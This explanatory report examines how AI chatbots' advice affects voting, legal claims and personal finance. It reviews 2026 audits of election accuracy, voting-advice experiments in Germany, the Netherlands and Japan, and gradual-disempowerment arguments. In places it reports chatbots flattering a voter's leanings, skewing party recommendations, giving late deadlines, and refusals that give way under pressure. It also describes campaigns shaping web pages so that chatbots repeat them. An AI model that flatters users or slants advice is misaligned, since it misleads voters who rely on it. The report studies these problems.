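# How AI advice could affect voting, the use of legal rights and the management of household money

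## What the concern is, and how advice turns into votes, claims and investments

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer many questions that people used to take to a search engine, a relative or a professional. Some of those questions concern people's legal powers to vote, press legal claims, and own and invest money. The term "AI mediation" covers every case in which an AI system selects what information, advice or services reach the person who needs them.

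The concern is that people can keep their votes, legal rights and control over their money, yet use each badly because the AI adviser they rely on is wrong, serves someone else's interests or is no longer available. A citizen who misses the registration deadline because of a chatbot's bad advice loses a vote just as surely as one turned away by an official. But many people have never had an adviser, and a competent, inexpensive one could make their votes, rights and savings worth more to them. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes both possibilities. AI systems could distort voters' choices if they are biased or persuasive, or inform those choices if they are balanced, and people could use AI to disenfranchise voters or to give citizens accurate information about their rights. Which outcome occurs is mostly an empirical question,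 and the answer may differ between voting, legal rights and household money.

### How many people ask

The most exact figures for the United States come from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the question wording and raw percentages. Asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes. Of those users, 86% said they search for information with chatbots, which is 42% of all adults. (NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* reports the 42% as a share of users, which understates the true share by about half.) The 49% includes occasional users, and daily use is lower, at 24% of adults according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The survey's list of purposes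 included news and medical advice but not voting, law or money, so these figures measure how many people use chatbots but not how many ask about those three subjects.

Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Older Americans vote at higher rates and own more, so for now the people with the most voting and financial power use chatbots least. But people who avoid chatbots can still encounter AI when they search online. In Pew's research, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

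The newest international figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries for it between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). In the six countries with earlier data, weekly use of generative AI rose from 34% in 2025 to 51%, and daily use from 16% to 28%. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38% had used it to get information in the past week, up from 11% two years before, and that 20% had used it for advice. Of the people who took advice from it, 76% trusted the answers. Some of that trust is self-selection, since people who distrust a chatbot tend to stop asking it. But only 21% said they use AI because it is more reliable than other sources, while 64% cited faster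 and easier answers. People seem to have chosen AI for convenience and then come to trust it, which matters more when they ask about a filing deadline than about a recipe.

Elections still account for only a small part of the use of AI for advice. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get election information in mid-October. AI agents, which act for a person by buying, filing or negotiating as well as answering questions, are not yet widely used either. Simon reports that 14% had used one for a real task in the past week and 67% had not used one at all.

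### From a question to a consequence

Advice affects a vote, a legal claim or a household's money only if each of four events happens in turn.

1. The person frames a question, and so decides which facts the system has to work with.
2. The system retrieves material, selects from it and words an answer.
3. The person believes the answer or doesn't, and then acts or lets the matter drop.
4. An institution responds: an election office counts a ballot, a court hears or dismisses a claim, a market delivers a gain or a loss.

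Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, consulted ChatGPT about his ballot for the November 2026 midterm elections. NPR reports that in September he spent hours discussing the candidates with it. ChatGPT had earlier refused to discuss politics with him, so its availability as an adviser had changed without his having any say. Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. When he raised immigration in the Senate race, ChatGPT gave a detailed record for the sitting senator and much less for her opponent, and it declined to fill the gap with generic positions of the opponent's party. This was careful, but it left him with a lopsided comparison. Johnson had also noticed that ChatGPT responds favourably to whatever he leans towards. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR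 that a voter may come away from such a conversation more confident without having learned much.

In a legal example, a tenant whose former landlord has kept her deposit asks a chatbot whether she can get it back. She doesn't mention which state she lives in or when she moved out, because she doesn't know that either matters. The chatbot retrieves another state's rule and presents it as certain. If the answer is too optimistic, she may file late or in the wrong court and lose. An answer that is too pessimistic leads her to drop the matter, which is worse in one respect, because she never meets the clerk or judge who could correct the mistake.

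Sound financial advice can still leave someone worse off if their question omits an important fact. Suppose a man inherits $8,000 and asks which index fund to buy (a fund that holds a whole market instead of a few chosen shares). He does not mention that he owes $8,000 on a credit card at 24% a year. A fund that returns 7% earns him $560 in the first year, while the card costs him about $1,920 in interest. A sound answer to his question leaves him about $1,360 worse off than if he had paid off the card. A good human adviser would have asked about debts before discussing funds. A chatbot can ask too, but whether it does depends on how its maker built it.

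People learn little about their adviser from the results of voting, going to court or investing. An election office will turn away a voter who comes on the wrong day, but it counts a misinformed vote the same as a well-informed one. Courts react to mistakes, sometimes harshly, but only to those of people who file. Investors all see their returns, yet these are so noisy that a bad fund can beat a good one for years. People therefore have to judge advice when they receive it, which is when they know least.

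It therefore helps to distinguish reliance from dependence. Reliance means acting on a system's answer in a given case, whether or not the answer is right. Dependence is a lasting condition in which a person can no longer do the task acceptably, or notice errors, without the system. Lisa Veldran, another voter in the NPR report, had worked for the city council of Madison, Wisconsin, for almost four decades when she had Gemini draw up a table comparing two candidates for governor. She relied on the table, at least in part, but she was not dependent on Gemini, since with her background she could presumably have made the table herself and would have spotted a gross error. A first-time voter looking at the same table might be dependent.

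Veldran also said that users should keep in mind who pays to build chatbots and what those people ultimately want. This concerns loyalty, the degree to which a system serves its user's interests over those of its maker, advertisers or others. Loyalty is separate from accuracy. A system can steer a saver towards its maker's business partners using only true statements. It can also get a deadline wrong even when it serves only the user's interests.

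### Four faults in an answer

An answer can be false, incomplete, slanted, or correct but unsuited to the person asking. These faults need to be treated separately because different checks reveal them.

A false answer might give the wrong polling day. Falsehood is the easiest of the faults to measure, because anyone with a list of questions and an answer key can catch it. An incomplete answer might give the correct deadline for a court claim but fail to mention that the claimant has to send a letter beforehand. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, and only a reader who already knew the procedure would notice the gap.

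Slant is hard to see in a single conversation. A comparison of two candidates can consist of true statements and still open with one candidate's successes and the other's scandals. One such answer proves little, since any summary has to leave things out. Stronger evidence comes from asking the same question many times, or while posing as different users, and finding that the omissions consistently favor the same side. Summerfield and colleagues argue that if many citizens get their political information from chatbots, even weak biases could shift the distribution of beliefs in that population.

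The advice given to the man with the credit card was a bad fit. Researchers have no general answer key for judging fit, because the right answer depends on a person's debts, plans, obligations and values. To measure it, they have to describe a whole person to the system or watch real people use it. Reducing one fault also doesn't necessarily reduce the others. For example, a more accurate model will give fewer false answers but may be just as slanted as the previous one.

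### What people used before

Without a chatbot, the tenant might have typed her question into a search engine, asked a friend who had been through a similar dispute, picked up a leaflet at the courthouse, paid a lawyer, or done nothing. An AI adviser should be compared with whichever of these she would have chosen. If she would have done nothing, a system that is right four times in five may help her a lot, provided the wrong answer does not do more harm than the four right ones do good. If she cancels an appointment with a competent lawyer to save the fee, the same system may harm her. An average over all users can hide both the benefit and the harm.

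AI advice can also be compared with that of an ideal adviser, who is competent, thorough, loyal and familiar with the person's circumstances. Companies and legislators need this comparison because they choose among systems that could be built, and being better than a leaflet is a low standard for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But falling short of an ideal adviser is not a good reason to tell a tenant who has no lawyer to avoid chatbots. Much of the argument over AI advice seems to come from using this comparison when the relevant one is with the help people would otherwise have, or the reverse.

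The alternatives to chatbots are changing too. Simon reports that 57% of respondents in the nine-country survey had seen AI-generated answers in search engines within a week, so a search engine is no longer an AI-free alternative. ECO finds that among people who use generative AI, the share who say they now use search engines less is 13 percentage points larger than the share who say they use them more. For news sites, the difference is 3 points. Voters told NPR that the decline of local newspapers had left them few other ways to learn about candidates for minor offices. Chatbots did not cause most of that decline, but if they draw readers away from the newspapers that remain, they will look better by comparison because the alternatives have got worse.

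People also click through to the original source more often from search engines than from chatbots. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets in which 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in users' habits, because both figures are shares of all respondents and only about one person in ten uses a chatbot for news in a given week.

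### Why some writers on AI risk give these powers extra weight

The concern about advice does not depend on a forecast of the labour market, because the tenant loses her deposit whatever happens to jobs. But some writers on AI risk consider votes, legal rights and capital especially important. Much of ordinary people's influence today comes from their work, which employers need, governments tax and workers can withhold by striking. If AI systems did most of that work more cheaply, people would have to rely more on votes, legal rights and whatever property they own for influence, so using them well would matter more.

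Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence step by step, without a sudden machine takeover, as AI replaces their part in the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that these systems serve human wants fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep them serving those wants partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to run. Both forms of control weaken as AI takes over that labour and thought. AI may also pursue any harmful incentives already in these systems more effectively than people did. The problem then spreads between the economy and politics, since companies can turn economic power into political influence and use that to gain more economic power. The process ends with people unable to command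 resources or affect outcomes, which the authors consider an existential catastrophe. In one of their scenarios, if AI systems come to draft and interpret most legislation, citizens may live under rules they cannot navigate without AI assistance. Elsewhere, the authors compare compulsory AI mediation to the present need for a lawyer in dealing with legal systems. That comparison is less gloomy than it sounds, because societies have long lived with that need and have given lawyers duties to their clients.

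*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a related problem, in which states and companies lose their reason to invest in people once they have AI that can replace human workers. The idea is modelled on the resource curse, the tendency of countries that live on oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens worse than countries with diverse economies do. Drago and Laine hold that powerful actors care about people for two reasons, the taxes or profits people bring in and their influence, through votes or credible threats, over who stays in power. Labour-replacing AI removes the first reason. It also raises the value of capital, because money can then buy superhuman labour directly, and those who already own a great deal gain a lasting advantage. The curse is a tendency with large exceptions, as their own cases show. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income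 per head, yet by 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to a strong democracy that predated its oil, and they cite research that traces Oman's welfare spending to its rulers' fear of revolt. The book's best argument for taking the vote seriously is that political leverage led Norway and Oman to invest in their citizens even though economic usefulness did not give them enough reason to.

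The two works disagree about how much that leverage can achieve. Drago and Laine want developers to align AI directly to individual users. This is close to the proposal for AI representatives, which are systems aligned to one person that advise and act for that person. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that work on individual systems is enough. They expect elections to lose influence as human labour does, because a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens. On their account, even excellent advice about how to vote would be worth less than it seems, because the vote would change less.

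## Whether chatbots answer factual questions about elections correctly

To vote, people have to register in time and go to the right place. In the United States, the rules differ between states and often between counties. There are more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026). Even minor procedures vary. In Scriber's *Before the Ballot Box, a Ballot Bot?* (2026), a former election official says that poll workers mark ballots in North Carolina but not in Maryland, so a social media warning against marked ballots would alarm North Carolinians about a routine step.

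### How a chatbot produces the answer

If someone asks a chatbot "When is the election and how do I register?", its language model can answer using only the patterns it learned from text collected up to a cut-off date. Most chatbots can also search the web. When a chatbot searches, it turns the question into search terms, receives a list of pages and summarizes passages from a few of them, usually with links.

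Answers are riskiest when the chatbot doesn't search first. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* that only a third of answers without citations were complete. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten of these answers were complete. The researchers think the models had probably not searched in these cases. DeepSeek's model treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 answers.

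A search can still turn up an outdated page. When election workers in Arizona cannot match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has limited time to confirm it. The deadline used to be five business days after the election, but for 2026 it was five calendar days, which moved it from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old rule. Because models from different companies made the same mistake, the researchers attribute it to a shortage of easily found, current pages.

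Sometimes the answer isn't on any web page. Voters usually have to enter their address in a form to find their polling place or congressional district, so a chatbot has to send them to the form or guess. The Washington Post examined 3,000 AI-written voter guides in October 2026. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to find the district for an exact address 48% of the time, and that when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. They therefore gave the right district for about four requests in ten. A missing answer is much less dangerous than a wrong one because the voter can see that it is missing, but Wilkins's article presents the 48% as an error rate.

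A chatbot's summary can also omit information that was on the source page. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 a ballot without them still counted if the signature matched. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 9 of the 36 answers to three broader questions about mail voting mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained that a ballot could count without them. A voter who doesn't already know about the rule is more likely to ask a broader question.

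### What the audits found

Besides the Washington Post, five groups published tests before the midterms of November 2026. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the democracy nonprofit States United, compared answers to standard questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI with official state websites. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and put them to six models in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good is testing seven chatbots with real voters' questions in a continuing study (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, collected 12,542 answers about the news from four chatbots (*Introducing NewsBench*). Testers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, posed as people sympathetic to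 election conspiracy theories. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the resulting brief, discussed it with Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

| Audit | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February 2026 | Registration, dates, polling places and candidates, mostly in three states | No factual errors in 402 answers |
| Innovating for the Public Good (from NPR), October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate; errors in 5.9% could mislead a voter |
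| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate |
| Brennan Center (from Hendrix), August 2026 | Election conspiracy theories | One in three had a factual error |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election news and issues | 90% failed on accuracy, neutrality or sources |

Much of this spread comes from differences in what each group counted as a fault. De la Fuente and colleagues failed answers that stated the right rule but left out a step, if a voter who followed them could lose a ballot or miss a deadline. These made up 16% of the total. Outdated and inaccurate answers together made up 12%, close to the 13.9% that Innovating for the Public Good found four months later with different questions. Forum AI's 90% includes answers that leaned to one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36% of election answers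 had a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

That is still about three times the rate for voting rules. Forum AI's voting-relevant topics include public opinion, Iran and the economy, and one wrong figure fails an answer. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a one-claim answer fails 2% of the time and a 20-claim answer fails 33% of the time. So a chatbot can be equally accurate per claim in short and long answers and still fail much more often on the long ones. Some of the failures may also be grading mistakes, because Forum AI used AI judges, which agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time.

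In the first round of the States United audit, in September and October 2025, researchers collected 497 answers in six states and found errors in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. They asked only how to register and when the primary and general elections were. In the second round, they asked more kinds of question and found no errors, so the improvement is probably real. But at least 79 of the 402 answers in that round were only lists of links, with no claims that could be wrong.

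Those lists appeared because Google changed its product during the study. From about 2 February 2026, its AI often answered election queries with nine words and a list of links, instead of the earlier 225 or so words. Spot checks showed that it still wrote summaries on other subjects. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the text telling voters where to start was gone. States United reports that mentions of the official state election site fell from 55.6% of answers to zero. This fall is partly due to how the answers were coded, since the new lists still included between one and two state government links on average. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, its answer listed accuracy, fewer invented claims and more profitable AI search as reasons. States United treats this as an acknowledgement of a commercial motive, but it is weak evidence because a chatbot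 can write a plausible account of its maker's reasons without any record of them.

ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races, and it mentioned the state's election site in only 39.4% of all its answers. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor and filing was still open, so this was a hard test. States United considers the problem structural because, it says, AI systems retrieve information only periodically. But a chatbot that searches when the voter asks could use the state's own list of filings. ChatGPT instead gave an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links per answer about governors' races, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the choice of sources, which a company can change.

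### Why the choice of states, language and chatbot matters

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with new rules, lawsuits or past controversies, where models are most likely to be out of date, and they warn against reading their results as a national average. In Ohio, only 52% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 82% in Pennsylvania. Across all ten states, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish answers, and omissions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gap. When the researchers asked in Spanish whether a resident could vote by mail, only 42% of answers were accurate and complete, 35 points below the English figure. The gap matters because people who find official English pages hard to read may have the most to gain from a chatbot.

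The form of a question also affects how well chatbots score. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, researchers put 2,100 questions about same-day news to six chatbots, many of which scored above 90% on multiple choice. Multiple-choice questions give the model the right answer as one of the options, which a voter who doesn't know the answer can't do.

Chatbots differ so much in accuracy that an average over several describes none of them well. On voting questions in the study by Innovating for the Public Good, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If each of the seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. ChatGPT did best in two other audits. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, against 64% for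 Claude, and Forum AI found at least one error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's. The three groups used different questions and standards, so their shared finding that ChatGPT was more accurate than Claude is better evidence than any one of their percentages.

Anthropic disputes how Innovating for the Public Good tested its chatbot, Claude. The researchers ran part of the study through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model without using the consumer app. An Anthropic spokesman told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore have been switched off. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website in a separate internal study and found similar results.

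Companies have made this objection before. In 2024 a Meta spokesman called an earlier audit "meaningless" because it had used the API. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* answered that voters may use the same models, without knowing it, inside apps that other companies build. That is a good reason to test the API, but it doesn't establish what users of the Claude app see. On election questions, the app shows a banner directing people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting information service, which an API test would miss. The banner gives voters a way to check a date, but it doesn't correct a wrong one in the answer. De la Fuente and colleagues used the API for five of their six models, with web search on, and list this as a limitation. States United used the public products and found no errors, which fits the idea that the interface matters, but it did not test Claude. Publishing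 answers to the same questions, collected on the same days through the API and the public apps, would settle the dispute.

Results also go out of date quickly. According to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024), election officials and researchers judged more than half of the answers from five models inaccurate in early 2024. Gemini, for example, wrongly answered that a Philadelphia postal code had no voting precinct. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October 2026 ChatGPT could use data on registration, deadlines and polling places that Democracy Works compiles with election officials. Most of the 2026 audits were done too early to measure the effect of this data.

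### From a wrong deadline to a lost vote

NPR describes one of Claude's errors in the October data. Claude was asked when the 2026 election in Michigan's 4th congressional district was and how to vote in it, and it gave online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Michigan accepts online registrations until 15 days before an election, which in 2026 meant 19 October. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a Michigan district asks a chatbot for the deadline in early October, and it answers 26 October, a week late. She therefore waits until the 24th to fill in the online form, which is too late to be on the roll for November. On election day the poll workers can't find her name. She can still register in person at the local clerk's office until 8 p.m. if she brings proof of where she lives. But if she comes to the polls after work without the right document, or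 can't reach the clerk in time, she loses her vote. In a state without election-day registration, she would already have lost it, without being told, when the deadline passed two weeks earlier.

Few people who get such an answer will lose their vote, because most are already registered or will act well before either date. A deadline that is a week too early does almost no harm, but an audit that only counts errors scores it the same as one that is too late. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* (2026) reports that Forum AI found another late deadline in a later test of eight models. Gemini gave election day, 3 November, as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania. The true deadline was a week earlier, and a ballot requested on election day would have come too late to use.

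### Pages written for chatbots to find

Companies have long arranged their web pages to rank high in search results. Generative engine optimisation is the same practice aimed at chatbots, and political campaigns have taken it up. Isabel Linzer, an elections policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that campaigns now think about formatting their material so that AI models are more likely to use it when they search the web. A campaign might guess what voters will ask, publish a page with that question as its heading, and answer it in two sentences that a chatbot can copy. If several sites repeat the answer, it can look well supported.

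Campaigns' efforts to influence chatbot answers should work best when little else has been written about a candidate. A chatbot can draw on thousands of articles about a presidential candidate, but the campaign's own page may be most of what it can find about a candidate for county office. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect who worked hardest to get into it.

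So far the audits give more reason to worry about answers on candidates than about answers on procedure. For questions about how to vote, 60% of the citations that de la Fuente and colleagues collected went to government sites and 25% to civic nonprofits, and they saw no sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the sources. Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy sources when asked "attack questions", which repeat opponents' criticisms of a candidate. These sources included sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check has flagged. The shift is probably because the people who write most about an attack are those who want it to spread. Wilkins reports that false statements in The Washington Post's voter guides usually traced back to websites that were themselves AI-generated.

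All seven chatbots also commonly cited the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi when the researchers asked who was winning a race and what the latest polls showed. Tim Chambers, who worked on the study, objects that these markets are often wrong and that people can manipulate them. Polls are often wrong too, and the more basic problem is that market prices and polls measure different things. A price of 80 cents on a one-dollar bet means traders put a candidate's chance of winning at about 80%. The same candidate may lead the polls by only a few points, so a voter who reads the price as a poll will mistake a close race for a landslide.

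Chatbots handle false claims better when many sources have already refuted them. Norden told Hendrix he was surprised that every chatbot the Brennan Center tested disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated pressure. About a third of the answers had broken links or misleading citations, but many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), all the chatbots rejected a false premise that Kremlin-aligned outlets had spread about the shelling of a Ukrainian monastery.

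Chatbots have more trouble with new or local claims. Five of the six models in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues failed to refute a misleading question about the illegal collection of ballots in North Carolina. AFP reports that in late October, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated a fabricated allegation against a Texas Senate candidate when the disinformation watchdog NewsGuard asked about it. When AFP repeated the test after the allegation had been widely debunked, the tools cited fact-checkers. If a lie is released in the last days of a campaign, chatbots may not correct it until after people have voted.

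### Whether people end up better informed

These audits don't show whether voters would have done better without a chatbot, because the researchers did not have people look up the same answers with a search engine or by calling an election office. The best evidence on that comparison comes from Britain and is about political issues, not voting procedure. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 people just after the July 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice.

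They then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Each person researched two of the topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an ordinary search engine, and then rated the statements again. Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, with an estimated effect of 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval includes moderate differences in either direction, but there was no sign that chatbots misinformed people. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

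In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Users of these versions learned about as much as users of the ordinary one. Taylor and Richey report similar results from American experiments in *AI chatbots and political learning*, which covered crime rates and vaccine safety in two nationally representative samples. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help and about as much as people who used Google.

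These results are compatible with audits that find errors in a third of answers, because an answer about immigration can get one figure wrong and still move the reader towards the truth, and search results contain errors as well. The same may not be true of a registration deadline, since a voter given a slightly wrong date can miss the deadline and be unable to vote. The British topics were also national ones that much has been written about, while most of the chatbots' worst failures in the audits involved recent or local rules. A team at the University of Maryland has begun a more relevant test. Scriber reports that the team is comparing voters who use a chatbot trained on official Maryland election information with voters who read the same information on official websites.

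## How chatbots influence the choice of a candidate

Chatbots can affect a voter's choice of candidate in three ways. They can match the voter's stated views to the candidates, select and frame the facts the voter reads, or argue for one side because someone instructed them to. The largest experiments are on the third, deliberate persuasion, which is the least like what happens when a person asks ChatGPT about their ballot.

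Few Americans so far ask chatbots how to vote. Van Green reports that among the 8% of adults who used chatbots for information on the 2026 elections, 76% wanted to know where the candidates stood on the issues and 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote. Those who wanted suggestions therefore made up about 3% of all adults.

### How matching works, and how a guess can reverse it

A voting advice application is a tool that compares a voter's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates. Voters have used such tools since at least the mid-2000s. The simplest way to score agreement is:

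match = 1 − (summed distance ÷ maximum distance)

The distance on each question is the gap between the voter's answer and the candidate's. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that gap can't exceed 4, so the total distance over three questions can't exceed 12. Suppose a voter answers 5, 1 and 4. Candidate A's positions are 4, 2 and 4. Candidate B matches the voter exactly on the first two questions but has never taken a position on the third.

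| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Summed distance | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 5 | 1 | 4 | | |
| Candidate A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 83% |
| Candidate B, if the model guesses 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Candidate B, if the model guesses 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 75% |

The chatbot's guess alone decides the advice, because B wins if it guesses that B's missing position is a 4 and A wins if it guesses 1. Dropping the third question doesn't solve the problem, because B then gains from having kept quiet, scoring 100% on the remaining two questions to A's 75%. ChatGPT avoided the worst option when it declined to guess the immigration policy of one of Adam Johnson's Senate candidates, but no way of handling such a gap is harmless.

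Voters also care more about some questions than others. If the first two questions count double in this example, A drops to 80%, while B gets 85% even with the unfavourable guess. The result also depends on how distance is measured. If B's third position turns out to be a 2, the candidates tie at 83% when the gaps are simply added up. Squaring the gaps first gives more weight to one large disagreement than to two small ones, so A wins by 96% to 92%.

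*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research with data from the Swiss platform Smartvote, in which seemingly small choices of this sort substantially changed the recommendations. Candidates can also misreport their positions, and whoever writes the questions decides which disagreements count. But the makers of voting advice applications nearly always publish their method, so critics can find such faults. A chatbot has to work out the candidates' positions from its training data or from web pages, and outsiders can't tell which formula it applies, if any.

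### Chatbots tested as voting advice applications

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) is the most direct test of how a chatbot matches voters to parties. The researchers used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers uploaded these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, 20 people at a time, and told it to reply with only the name of the one party each person should vote for. They left out age, class and education. They write that Gemini worked from preferences and priorities alone, but the columns they list as kept for the upload include the party each person had voted for, which could have influenced Gemini's advice.

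For comparison, the researchers calculated which party a conventional voting advice application would have recommended. They multiplied the gap between the voter's and the party's positions on each issue by the importance the voter gave that issue, then added up the results. The party positions came from a 2024 survey of country experts.

Gemini chose the same party as this expert model for 68% of the voters. Its advice would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to their stated views than the one they had voted for, and about 12% to a party further away. For just over a third, Gemini named the party they had already chosen. This comparison with actual votes makes Gemini look better than it is, because people vote for many reasons besides three issues, and almost any method that considers only those issues will find parties that match voters' views on them more closely.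 The 68% agreement with the expert model is more informative, but it still means that Gemini would have recommended a party that fitted the voter less well than another on the ballot in nearly one case in three.

Gemini's errors also favoured some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, compared with 19% for the expert model, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. Mostly it confused parties on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model would have sent to the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of the recommendations that Die Linke lost went to the Social Democrats. When Atkinson and Saproza ran the whole test again, the totals for each party hardly moved, but 15% of the voters got a different party.

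The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found a similar pattern when it compared four well-known chatbots with two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' top match was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for the alliance. The University of Amsterdam (2025) notes that parties such as the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

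The authority attributed the faults to the way chatbots work and did not accuse anyone of rigging them, The Jakarta Post (2025) reports. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the faults may arise because much-discussed parties appear more often in the training data. A model trained on more text about the most discussed party on each side would tend to recommend that party, which would fit both the German and the Dutch results.

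In the last week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party various voter profiles should support. Stanford APARC, an Asia-Pacific research centre, reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, a small party, for left-leaning profiles. The researchers trace this to the information AI systems can access. If they are right, a party can gain recommendations just by leaving its material open to AI systems.

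Atkinson and Saproza found that the people who know least about politics might benefit most from a chatbot's advice. The predicted gain from following Gemini's advice rather than voting as they actually did was 43% higher for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Conventional voting advice applications mostly reach young, educated people who already follow politics, whereas chatbots are available in apps that people already use. However, the gains depend on voters being able to express their positions, and the importance of each, as numbers, which hardly anyone does in a real conversation.

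Teams in the United States and Canada have tested AI tools built to inform voters. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party attachment to discuss their priorities with a voting advice chatbot. Sevi reports big effects on participants' knowledge. In Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people who used an AI guide built on nonpartisan data chose candidates closer to their policy preferences than a comparison group did.

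### Leaky refusals

The German researchers instructed Gemini to name a party. When ordinary users ask the consumer apps to do so, the apps tend to refuse at first, and how long they keep refusing depends on what the user types next.

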